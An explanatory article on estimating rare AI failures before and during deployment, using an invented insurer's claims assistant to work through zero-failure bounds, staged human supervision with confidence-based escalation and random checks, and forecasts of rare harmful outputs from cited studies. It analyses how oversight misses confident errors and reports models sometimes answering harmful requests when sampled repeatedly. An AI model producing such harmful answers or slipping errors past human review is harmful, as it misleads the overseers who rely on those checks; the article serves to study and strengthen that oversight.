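# Rare failures that short trials miss, and how supervised early operation with confidence-based escalation catches them

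## The problem and the remedy in one worked example

Organisations increasingly let AI systems settle routine cases, such as insurance claims and prescription renewals. Before letting a system act on its own, they usually test it in a trial, which may cover a few hundred or a few thousand cases. In live operation, when the system works on real cases whose outcomes affect people, it can receive that many in a day. An error that occurs only on unusual inputs can therefore be absent from the trial and still happen dozens of times a month afterwards.

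The usual remedy is to treat the early months of live operation as a continuation of the test. People supervise the system closely at first, take over the cases it is least sure of, and gradually reduce their supervision as it builds a good record. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing highly capable AI models, described the general idea that a developer should deploy a model on a small scale first and then more widely as evidence of its safety accumulates.

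### What the trial misses

This example and its numbers are invented. An insurer uses an AI assistant to settle 100,000 claims a month. When an heir files a claim after the policyholder has died, the assistant always pays the wrong person. Such claims make up 1 in 2,000 cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the assistant makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate, the share of live cases on which it makes an error that matters, is then 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%.

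The insurer first ran a trial on 500 claims, which it picked at random from its files. Each claim had a 99.95% chance of not being an heir's claim, so the chance that the trial contained none at all was 0.9995 multiplied by itself 500 times, which comes to about 78%. More than three times out of four, then, this assistant gets a perfect score. Nobody has to have been careless for that to happen. At the insurer's volume, 500 claims are less than four hours of live operation. (A perfect score does put a ceiling on the failure rate, the zero-failure bound, but after 500 cases the ceiling stands at roughly 0.6%, about twelve times the true rate here.)

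In live operation, the expected number of failures is the number of cases times the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a paper on testing language models with many repeated prompts, uses the same calculation to estimate failures in service from test results. Here it gives 50 misdirected payments a month. The actual count will vary by chance, mostly between 36 and 64, but a month with none is practically impossible.

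The product depends on what the operator counts as an error. The same paper repeats its calculation under three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, and the widest also covers failures to refuse and gibberish. The insurer has a similar choice. If it also counted a payment to the right person with a clumsy covering letter as an error, its failure rate would probably be much higher.

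To cover heirs' claims and every other unusual kind of claim in the trial, the insurer would have had to think of them all in advance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all. Insurance is a fairly simple case, yet even there the list of odd circumstances has no obvious end.

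A trial can also miss common failures. Suppose that 1 claim in 20 arrives in Spanish and the assistant gets all of these wrong, which makes 5,000 failures a month. Suppose also that the insurer took its trial cases only from English-language files. A random sample of 500 from all claims would have contained about 25 of these failures, and the chance of its containing none is below one in a hundred billion, so the trial did not miss them through bad luck. A trial would also miss payments to the wrong payee, however common, if its graders checked the amount of each payment but not the payee's name.

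*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on how measurement breaks down in AI systems, has a class for such cases, in which the measurement is absent or misconfigured, or the test queries do not match the live ones. It adds that they seldom surface as incidents, because no alert fires. Testing more cases helps catch a rare failure but not an unmeasured one. A sample drawn only from English claims contains no Spanish ones, whether it has 500 claims or 50,000, so the insurer has to change how it draws the cases or what it checks in them. Live supervision would reveal the Spanish claims within the hour, because reviewers would be handling them. But the reviewers would still miss the wrong payees if they worked from the graders' checklist, which does not cover payees.

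### The parts of the remedy

The simplest protection would be for a person to review every claim before the insurer pays it. At two minutes a claim, that would take about 3,300 hours a month, or about twenty full-time staff, and the insurer presumably bought the assistant to avoid employing them. The remedy requires less human attention.

Its central device is escalation, which means passing a case to a person instead of letting the system's output take effect. Here, each output gets a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the output is to be correct, and outputs that score below a threshold go to a reviewer. Calling the system "unsure" means only that this score is low.

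*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in organisations, treats "cannot be determined" as an outcome, which may well be the right one for a file with missing data. Whether a person should review the file before anyone acts on it is a separate decision, because an assistant can be rightly confident that a claim cannot be decided, or unsure of a plain yes.

Escalation misses confident errors, which are wrong outputs with scores high enough to avoid escalation. If the assistant pays the wrong heir and attaches a high score, for example, the case is not escalated to a person. The random check addresses this by having people review cases picked at random from those the system did not escalate. Because the selection ignores the score, a confident error is as likely to be reviewed as any other case in that group.

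Escalated cases wait for a person's approval, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean by a "human in the loop". Random checks can also take place after the system has acted. A reviewer who then finds a wrong payment has to recover the money, and a wrong prescription may be impossible to undo.

The remaining part is the stage, a period of live operation with a fixed level of human review and a stated condition for reducing it. People may review everything at first, and later only the escalated cases and a random sample. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) describes stages like these for medicine. At the lowest level, the system only observes and raises alerts. Above that, it makes recommendations, and people review all its outputs. At the top level, it acts directly in a few clearly defined uses, still under supervision. Each level sets what the system may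 do given the evidence so far.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) combines these parts for an AI that renews prescriptions. Physicians review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before the renewals go out, and for the next 1,000 patients after they go out. They then review a monthly sample of 5–10%. Complex or conflicting cases go to a physician throughout. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the system moves to the next phase only after it has shown consistent safety in the current one.

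Escalation directs reviewers to the cases where errors are most likely, provided that the confidence scores are reliable, and random checks show whether they are. The first stage uses heavy review to find the faults that the trial missed, before most of the supervision ends.

### Following the 50 failures

Suppose the insurer has reached a later stage. The assistant escalates 10% of all claims, so its coverage, the share it handles without escalation, is 90%. It escalates 60% of heirs' claims, perhaps because the name on the form often doesn't match the name on the policy. Reviewers have a catch rate of 80%, meaning they recognise and correct 80% of the wrong outputs they see. They also check a random 5% of the claims the assistant doesn't escalate.

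Of the month's 50 failures, escalation sends 30 to reviewers, who correct 24 and miss 6. The other 20 are confident errors. The random check selects 1 of these on average, and the reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing the error, which brings the expected number of corrections to 24.8. About 25 of the 50 failures get through, and no one reviewed 19 of those.

In general, let e be the share of failures that the system escalates, a the share of unescalated cases that people check at random, and r the catch rate. The share of failures that escapes is

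1 − e·r − (1 − e)·a·r

The first subtraction removes failures that reviewers catch after escalation, and the second removes those they catch in a random check. With the example's numbers, the share that reviewers miss is 1 − 0.48 − 0.016, or 50.4%. Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter.

| Setting | e | a | r | Share that escapes | Failures a month, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
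| The example | 60% | 5% | 80% | 50.4% | 25 |
| Twice as many random checks | 60% | 10% | 80% | 48.8% | 24 |
| Better reviewers | 60% | 5% | 95% | 41.1% | 21 |
| Better escalation | 80% | 5% | 80% | 35.2% | 18 |
| People review every case | 60% | 100% | 80% | 20.0% | 10 |
| No failure escalated | 0% | 5% | 80% | 96.0% | 48 |

Doubling the random checks saves less than one claimant a month. Random checks at this level are close to useless for catching individual errors, so their value has to lie in what reviewers learn from them about the errors that escalation misses. Reviewers learn this slowly, because the checks find few errors. The accepted error rate, the share of errors among the cases the system did not escalate, is 20 in 90,000 here, so a month's 4,500 random checks contain one error on average. The chance that reviewers recognise at least one in a given month is about 56%.

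Full review still lets 10 failures through because reviewers don't catch every failure they see. The formula can be rewritten as 1 − r·[e + (1 − e)·a], where the square bracket is the share of failures that a person sees, 62% in the example. The catch rate r multiplies that whole share, so it limits how much escalation and random checks can help. Bengio and colleagues define defence-in-depth as several layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain when one fails. Escalation and random checks rely on the same reviewers, so they are not fully independent. If heirs' claims are hard for those reviewers to judge, both layers get weaker.

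Moving from full review to the later stage lets through 15 more misdirected payments a month, but staff review 14,500 claims instead of 100,000, which takes under 500 hours. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a failure does, so an insurer that can recover the money will judge it differently from a hospital.

The formula uses the same catch rate for escalated and randomly picked cases, although reviewers may look harder when they know the system was unsure. It also counts a late discovery as a catch. And it assumes that nobody learns anything during the month, which understates the benefit of the remedy. Reviewers correct an heir's claim on most days, and someone who compares a week's corrections has a fair chance of seeing what they have in common. The insurer can then send every heir's claim to a person regardless of its score, which raises e to 100% and cuts the monthly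 failures to 10, or repair the assistant and cut them to zero. Most of the case for supervised early operation is that understanding a fault lets the insurer prevent later wrong payments as well as correct individual ones.

### Four premises

The remedy works only if four things are true. Each is an empirical claim, and each gets its own test further on.

1. *The failures turn up early in live use*, while supervision is still close. At 100,000 claims a month this one does. An insurer with 1,000 claims a month would have a 61% chance of seeing no heir's claim in the whole of the first month. Other kinds of input come only at certain times of year, or only after a change in the law.

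2. *The system is unsure when they do.* This is e in the formula. Nothing guarantees that an input which is unusual in a way that matters will also get a low score. To the assistant, an heir's claim with a tidy form may look like any other claim.

3. *The reviewer catches them.* This is r. The 80% in the example is a guess, and it has to hold for people who have just approved a long run of correct outputs and have no particular reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

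4. *The record justifies less supervision.* The people who decide on the next stage go by the errors that reviewers found. In the example the month's record lists about 25 errors, all of them corrected. The 25 that escaped are not in it unless a claimant complains, so anyone who reads the record as a count of failures will put the failure rate at half its true value. The error grows as the safeguards get worse. In the last row of the table, where the assistant escalates none of its failures, the record for the month would show 2 errors and omit 48.

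## What a trial with no failures can rule out

A perfect score on 500 claims left the insurer with a ceiling of roughly 0.6% on the failure rate. The ceiling comes from a short piece of algebra. If p is the failure rate and the cases are independent of one another, a trial of n cases has a chance of (1 − p)^n of containing no failure. For a tiny p this chance is close to 1, so a clean trial is no surprise. It shrinks as p grows, and the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

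(1 − p)^n = 0.05

A system that fails more often than this would have had less than one chance in twenty of a clean trial. Taking natural logarithms turns the equation into n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the solution is

p ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 belongs to the 95%. Someone who wants 99% confidence has to use 4.6/n, and someone content with 50% can use 0.7/n.

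The rule comes from medicine, where James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 paper on how to read reports that a drug or procedure had not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for trials of more than 30 patients, including a surgeon's own run of operations without a disaster. Doctors needed the reminder partly because the textbook formula for a margin of error multiplies by the observed rate, so with no events it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximate methods cannot handle a count of zero, and that studies without adverse events often gave no interval.

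If the trial contains one failure, the equation gains a term for the n places where that failure could have occurred: (1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05. The upper bound on p then rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. With two failures, it is about 6.3/n.

| Cases in the trial | Bound after no failures | After one | After two | Monthly failures a clean trial still allows, at 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
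| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1,190 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.021% | 10 |

The top row shows the size of the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot. If the physicians found nothing wrong in that phase, and each patient counts as one case, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 84.

An operator who insists on a perfect record but accepts a short trial can end up with weaker evidence than a longer trial with one failure would give. One failure in 1,000 cases supports an upper bound of 0.47% on the failure rate, while no failures in 500 cases supports an upper bound of 0.60%.

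The rule also gives the trial size needed to rule out a given failure rate. To rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000, the insurer would have needed about 6,000 claims without a failure, twelve times what it tested. A random sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one heir's claim. At two minutes a claim, checking 6,000 would take 200 hours, or five weeks for one person, so a longer trial was practical for this fault. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take 3 million claims and 100,000 hours.

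### Road deaths and 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. In the United States in 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If each mile is a case, p is 0.0000000109, so the cars would have to drive 3/p, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet at the time, 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

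Even 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies during the trial. A car as safe as a human driver would be involved in three deaths on average over that distance, and would have a 5% chance of finishing with none. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, so the test would reject it 78% of the time even though it would save lives.

Showing that the cars are *better* than people means counting deaths on both sides and comparing. Suppose the cars' true rate is 20% lower. Over 5 billion miles one would expect 43 deaths with the cars, against 54 with human drivers. A count with an expected value of 43 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the gap of 11 is just large enough to be statistically significant if the count lands where it should. Half the time it lands higher, and the test fails to detect a real improvement. The general formula is

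n = λ·((1.645 + z)/(h − λ))²

where h is the human death rate per mile and λ the cars'. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and z sets the chance of detecting the improvement: 0 for a 50% chance, 0.842 for 80%. With 80%, Kalra and Paddock get 11 billion miles, about 500 years for the fleet of 100. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are far more expensive to prove. For cars 5% safer than people, the distance is 215 billion miles.

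These totals depend heavily on how rare the event is. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and ruling out a worse rate takes only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which the same fleet could drive in two months. Whether frequent minor events can be used to estimate the risk of rare grave ones is a separate question, and forecasting from near misses depends on the answer.

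Regulators must also decide whether to allow mass use before they have evidence from large-scale operation. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a system-safety mailing list, stressed that the RAND calculation applies to this decision, not to judging a vehicle after years of large-scale operation. The contributor drew a comparison with airliners, most large types of which turn out to have low accident rates, though nobody knows at certification whether a new type will be an exception. Kalra and Paddock themselves concluded that pilot studies might be an essential step before widespread use, with rules that regulators revise as the evidence comes in.

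### What prior belief contributes

The 95% confidence bound of 0.6% means that if the failure rate were higher than that, a trial of 500 would have had at most a 5% chance of producing no failures. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.6%. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) call the two meanings radically different, though people base decisions on either.

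To get an actual probability, someone has to state how plausible each possible failure rate was before the trial. In this Bayesian approach, that starting belief is called the prior. The posterior, or belief after the trial, comes from multiplying each rate's prior probability by the chance that the rate would have produced the observed result, then rescaling so that the total is 1.

After the same clean trial, the probability that an assistant is unreliable depends heavily on how common unreliable assistants are. Suppose, for simplicity, that assistants of this type are either good, failing once in 10,000 cases, or bad, failing once in 200. A good one passes a trial of 500 cases without a failure 95% of the time, and a bad one about 8% of the time. If one assistant in ten is bad, a clean trial lowers the probability that this one is bad to 1%. If half are bad, it lowers the probability to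 8%, and if nine in ten are bad, to 44%.

An assessor who knows nothing about the failure rate might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under that prior, the probability that the rate exceeds b after n clean cases is (1 − b)^(n+1), so the Bayesian bound matches the rule of three for n + 1 clean cases. The chance that the next m cases are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 500 clean claims, the insurer would have an even chance of 500 more without a failure, and a 0.5% chance of a clean first month.

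Software engineers encountered this result in the 1990s, when they had to certify computers for aircraft. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that a continuously running program that has worked for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of working for as long again. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior belief would therefore have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, to give it even odds of running for another billion. The requirement is defensible, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over a 30-year life.

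They then asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to be satisfied with a shorter test. In their example, the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that yields this conclusion already put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so the thousand hours raised it by only about four percentage points. Other priors that yield the same conclusion start even closer to 50%. Anyone who believes such a strong claim after a short test therefore believed it almost as strongly before.

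A developer's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

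How low a failure rate a tester can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Readers have sometimes taken the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, but Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote it, rejected that reading in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The insurer's assistant, with a fault at 1 in 2,000, is far from the limit of what testing can show, but an AI whose rare error kills someone would be close to it. The 1993 paper also mentions a way round the problem, which is to design the wider system so that nobody needs to trust the software that far. British guidance for nuclear plants told assessors not to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice means adding separate safety mechanisms. Human supervision likewise reduces how far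 people need to trust an AI system.

### Using only the beliefs an assessor can defend

The Bayesian method is weak when the trial contains no failures, because the result then depends on details of the prior that nobody has good grounds for. Two people with different priors would reach similar results if they had plenty of data. For example, the Jeffreys prior, a second standard prior that is also supposed to be neutral for people who claim no knowledge, gives somewhat more weight to rates near 0 and 1. It turns the rule of three into a rule of 1.9, so the same 500 clean cases give a bound of 0.38% instead of 0.60%.

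Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor avoid choosing a full prior. The assessor states only a belief he or she can justify, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 20,000". Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the trial.

For a clean trial, the worst case is easy to describe. Call the assessor's target g, the confidence that the system meets it q, and the bound that the assessor would like to claim b. The least favourable prior places all of q exactly at g, the worst rate that still counts as meeting the target. It places the remaining 1 − q just above b, where a system is bad enough to break the claim but otherwise as likely as possible to have passed the trial. After n clean cases, the odds in favour of the claim are q·(1 − g)^n to (1 − q)·(1 − b)^n. Posterior confidence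 of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19·(1 − q)/q)/(b − g)

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied this method to the RAND problem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They consider a developer who aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to claim with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the developer can justify 90% confidence in the target before road testing, 69 million miles without a death are enough. With only 10% confidence, the developer needs 476 million, more than RAND's 275 million. By the formula, the two methods agree when q is a little under one half, so the classical figure is roughly what a cautious assessor would require if they thought the cars were about as likely as not to meet the target.

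For the insurer, suppose b is 1 in 2,000 and g is 1 in 20,000. An assessor who can justify a q of 80% needs about 3,500 claims without a failure, and one who can justify only 20% needs about 9,600, compared with 6,000 under the rule of three.

The result then depends heavily on q. For the cars, Zhao and colleagues would base q on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional methods without relying on machine learning. The longer 2020 version of the work suggests asking what fraction of similar systems, after similar verification, proved free of safety faults in long use. An insurer that buys a language model has little evidence of this kind. It could build a simple rule into the payment system, such as a block on payments to anyone the policy doesn't name, and that rule would justify a high q for one type of error. For the assistant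 as a whole, the insurer could probably defend only a modest q, and the method then requires more testing than the rule of three. No number of clean cases can support a claim of a failure rate below the target g, because the worst-case prior gives no probability to rates below g.

Some statisticians object to such deliberate caution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be candid than conservative, and that the analyst should put all the available information into the prior and use the full range of the posterior. It warns that upper bounds and supposedly neutral priors may backfire when someone uses them in a later decision. For example, suppose the assistant's actual error rate is 0.05%, but the insurer has only an upper bound of 0.6%. If the insurer compares that bound with its clerks' known error rate of 0.4%, it will keep the clerks,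 even though the assistant makes fewer errors. The objection is fair when the decision compares two error rates and someone has real prior information. It is weaker when the "information" is mainly a vendor's confidence in its product.

### How much of live traffic the trial never contained

So far we have not distinguished between kinds of claim, but the insurer's main worry is whether the trial missed many of them. We can estimate this from the trial data alone, using a method that Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953.

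The unseen share is the share of live cases that belong to kinds absent from the trial. The Good-Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in the trial by n. Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 claims, sorts them into kinds, and finds 60 kinds with a single claim each. The estimated unseen share is 60/1,000, or 6%. At the insurer's volume, that is about 6,000 claims a month.

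The number of kinds that appeared exactly once can be used to estimate how often a new kind will appear. If we pick one of the thousand claims at random, there is a 6% chance that none of the other 999 is of the same kind, because 60 of the thousand were the only one of their kind. The next live claim is in nearly the same position relative to the thousand, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 6%. If another 25 kinds appeared exactly twice, the usual formula gives this estimate a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

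Deciding what counts as a kind is difficult. If the insurer sorts claims only into "car", "home" and "life", it will find no kind with a single claim and estimate an unseen share of zero. If it counts every combination of details as a kind, each claim is unique and the estimate is 100%. A useful definition lies between these, with claims grouped so that the assistant tends to get all of a group right or all of it wrong. People cannot always see those groups, because a combination of ordinary things can matter even when none of them does alone. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for some 30 years, gives the example of a person standing with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car must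 wait until the worker turns the sign round.

The assistant may handle an unseen kind of claim correctly. If it handled all 60 one-off kinds correctly, that is some evidence that it copes with unfamiliar claims. Treated as a small trial of their own, those 60 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3/60, or 5%, on such claims by the rule of three. Five per cent of the 6% unseen share is 0.3% of all claims, the same as the overall bound for a clean trial of 1,000. The two calculations agree because the rule of three already covers unseen kinds, provided that the trial is a random sample of live traffic and nobody has tuned the assistant to it. Good-Turing also helps locate the remaining risk. The insurer can ask for extra review of claims that match nothing in the trial, which is a far smaller job than reviewing everything.

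### Why removing faults one at a time can be slow

How quickly repairs during early operation bring the failure rate down depends on whether the failures come from a few causes or from many.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives two cases in which a self-driving car initially meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, so the initial failure rate can't distinguish them. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the engineers meet each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing reveals about 1% of them, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

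The insurer's assistant, which fails only on heirs' claims, resembles the first car. A second assistant could have the same failure rate of 1 in 2,000, but spread over 1,000 kinds of claim that each occur once in 2 million claims. It would also make 50 wrong payments in the first month. If reviewers see every wrong payment, and the insurer repairs each cause at the end of the month without breaking anything, the first assistant makes no more errors. The second makes 48 the next month, and still makes 27 a month after a year of such repairs. A first stage of three months would have uncovered about 140 of its 1,000 faults. The premise that failures turn up early in live use is therefore only partly true of the second assistant, because some failure turns up almost daily but most kinds of failure do not appear in the first three months.

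The insurer can tell the two assistants apart after a month by applying Good-Turing to the failures alone. All 50 of the first assistant's failures have the same cause. About 48 of the second assistant's 50 failures each have a cause seen only once, so an estimated 95% of its future failures will come from causes nobody has seen yet. If reviewers keep finding new causes, that is a bad sign even when the monthly total is low.

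There is evidence that real software can resemble the second assistant. Littlewood and Strigini cite data that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984 on the faults in some large systems. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. With thousands of customers, such a fault still causes an error somewhere every year or so, but removing it makes almost no difference to any one customer. Littlewood and Strigini also describe tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the testers had run the program for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimated mean time had risen to 1,054. Total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, while the program had become less than four times as reliable. Testing tends to find frequent faults first,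 so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less.

Repairs can also fail. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix may introduce a fault worse than the old one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix by observation is another long run without failures. Repairs are less certain in machine learning than in ordinary code, because engineers usually retrain the system on new examples instead of correcting a line. Koopman's recent essay cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that the cause is "end-to-end" learning, where one network does the whole job from sensors to steering.

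It is still unknown how heavy the tail of rare events is in most applications. Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and Adams's figures concern operating software of the early 1980s. An insurer's claims are surely less varied than a city street. But wherever the tail is heavy, the conclusion of Koopman's summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), applies. It concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make the system safe enough, so the system also needs a way to detect when it has met something unexpected. The insurer's remedy uses the confidence score for this.

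### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, that they represent live traffic, and that the graders recognise failures. Real trials often violate all three assumptions at once. The table shows how the insurer's bound after a trial of 500 claims with no failures changes in some plausible situations.

| Situation | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.6% |
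| Claims come in batches of 10 that succeed or fail together | 5.8% |
| The trial left out 5% of live traffic | 5.6% |
| Graders recognise half of the failures | 1.2% |

Independence fails when cases resemble one another. If the insurer's 500 claims come from 50 storms, with ten near-identical claims from each, the trial covers only 50 distinct situations. The resemblance is usually only partial, so survey statisticians divide n by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the size of a batch and ρ is the correlation within it. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the 500 claims are equivalent to about 135 independent ones, and the bound rises to 2.2%. The same problem arises when testers write 50 questions and rephrase each of them ten times. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the failures of self-driving cars may not be independent from one mile to the next, but consider independence an acceptable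 approximation in many practical situations. That may be true for miles of road, but it seems much more doubtful for a trial of a few hundred documents from one office. Wrongly assuming independence nearly always makes the bound too low.

If a trial leaves out part of live traffic, we have to assume when calculating the bound that the system fails on all of that part, as the assistant did on the Spanish claims. With 5% missing, the bound is that 5% plus 0.6% of the rest. If the testers instead fill the trial with awkward claims, and those are harder for the assistant, it will fail less often in live use than in the trial, so the bound will be higher than it needs to be.

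Even a representative sample covers only one period and one version of the system, and the insurer's vendor may replace the underlying model. Zhao and colleagues remark that if a test car killed someone, the necessary redesign might make the earlier data obsolete. A cautious operator would restart the count after any substantial change, unless it had good reason to think the old cases still applied.

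A clean trial is also weaker evidence if the insurer repeats the trial until the assistant passes. If the developer repairs the failures and runs the same 500 claims again, a perfect score shows only that the repairs worked on those claims. Drawing fresh claims each time is better, but the number of attempts still matters. An assistant that fails on 1 case in 200 has an 8% chance of a clean trial of 500. Over five attempts without any improvement, it has a 35% chance of at least one clean trial, so an insurer that reports only the successful attempt will publish a bound that is too low.

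If graders recognise a share s of the failures, they can report failures at a rate of p·s, and the bound becomes 3/(n·s). Graders who are too strict instead mark correct outputs as failures, which pushes the bound up. Records of human errors are incomplete too, which complicates comparisons with people. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but an estimated 382 once unreported ones are included. A test car whose instruments log every bump will look worse than it is when compared with the lower figure.

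The formula for s assumes that graders miss failures at random, so it does not cover a blind spot such as never checking the payee's name. Littlewood and Strigini noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, which made doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output is right, more important. The insurer could generate a million artificial claims, have a program check the answers, and obtain a bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate if it found no failures. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the program ignores the payee's name, there is the same chance that the million clean results are no evidence about heirs' claims.

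## Forecasting failures the trial did not see

The zero-failure bound uses only whether the system failed in each trial case. The main objection is that a trial can provide much more information. Assistants like the insurer's usually run on a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it has computed. The same claim submitted twice may therefore get a right answer and then a wrong one, so each case has its own probability of failure. The bound counts a pass on a claim with a 1 in 50 chance of failure the same as a pass on one with a one in a billion chance, though only the first is a near miss.

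Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that testing each request once can miss many of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

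### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned such probabilities into a forecast. They start from the chance p that a given query produces the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. One can estimate p by running the query many times or, if the behaviour is one exact sentence, calculate it from the model's token probabilities. They then convert p into a score,

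ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p but spreads out the tiny values. A p of 0.01% has a score of −2.22, a p of 0.1% has −1.93, and a p of 50% has 0.37.

Next they rank the trial's queries by score. Let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. In a trial of 1,000, S is about 1 in 1,000 at the highest score and about 1 in 100 at the tenth highest. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

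ln S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed. Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest query in a live operation of n queries.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, the line becomes straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues argue only loosely that their scores should be of this type, by analogy with the regular way a model's errors shrink during training, so the method has to be judged by how well it forecasts.

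Suppose the insurer runs a clean trial of 1,000 claims and measures p for each. The fitted line gives 0.01% (10⁻⁴) for the claim with the tenth-highest p and 0.1% (10⁻³) for the highest. The size of the exponent therefore falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as claims become ten times rarer. Because the line is straight, the exponent falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

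| One claim in | has at least this chance of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | trial |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | trial |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |

The riskiest claim of the month would have about a 2% chance of going wrong. Adding up the chances the line gives for the month's 1,000 riskiest claims comes to about half a failure a month. The rule of three, applied to the same trial, gives an upper limit of 300 failures a month, so the forecast is a much stronger claim if it is right.

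Jones and colleagues tested how often the forecast is right by having a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They divided the queries into trial sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate live sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and used each trial set to forecast the highest p in a live set. They did this for two of Anthropic's 2024 models and the base versions of both. They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the trial's scores instead of a line to the top ten.

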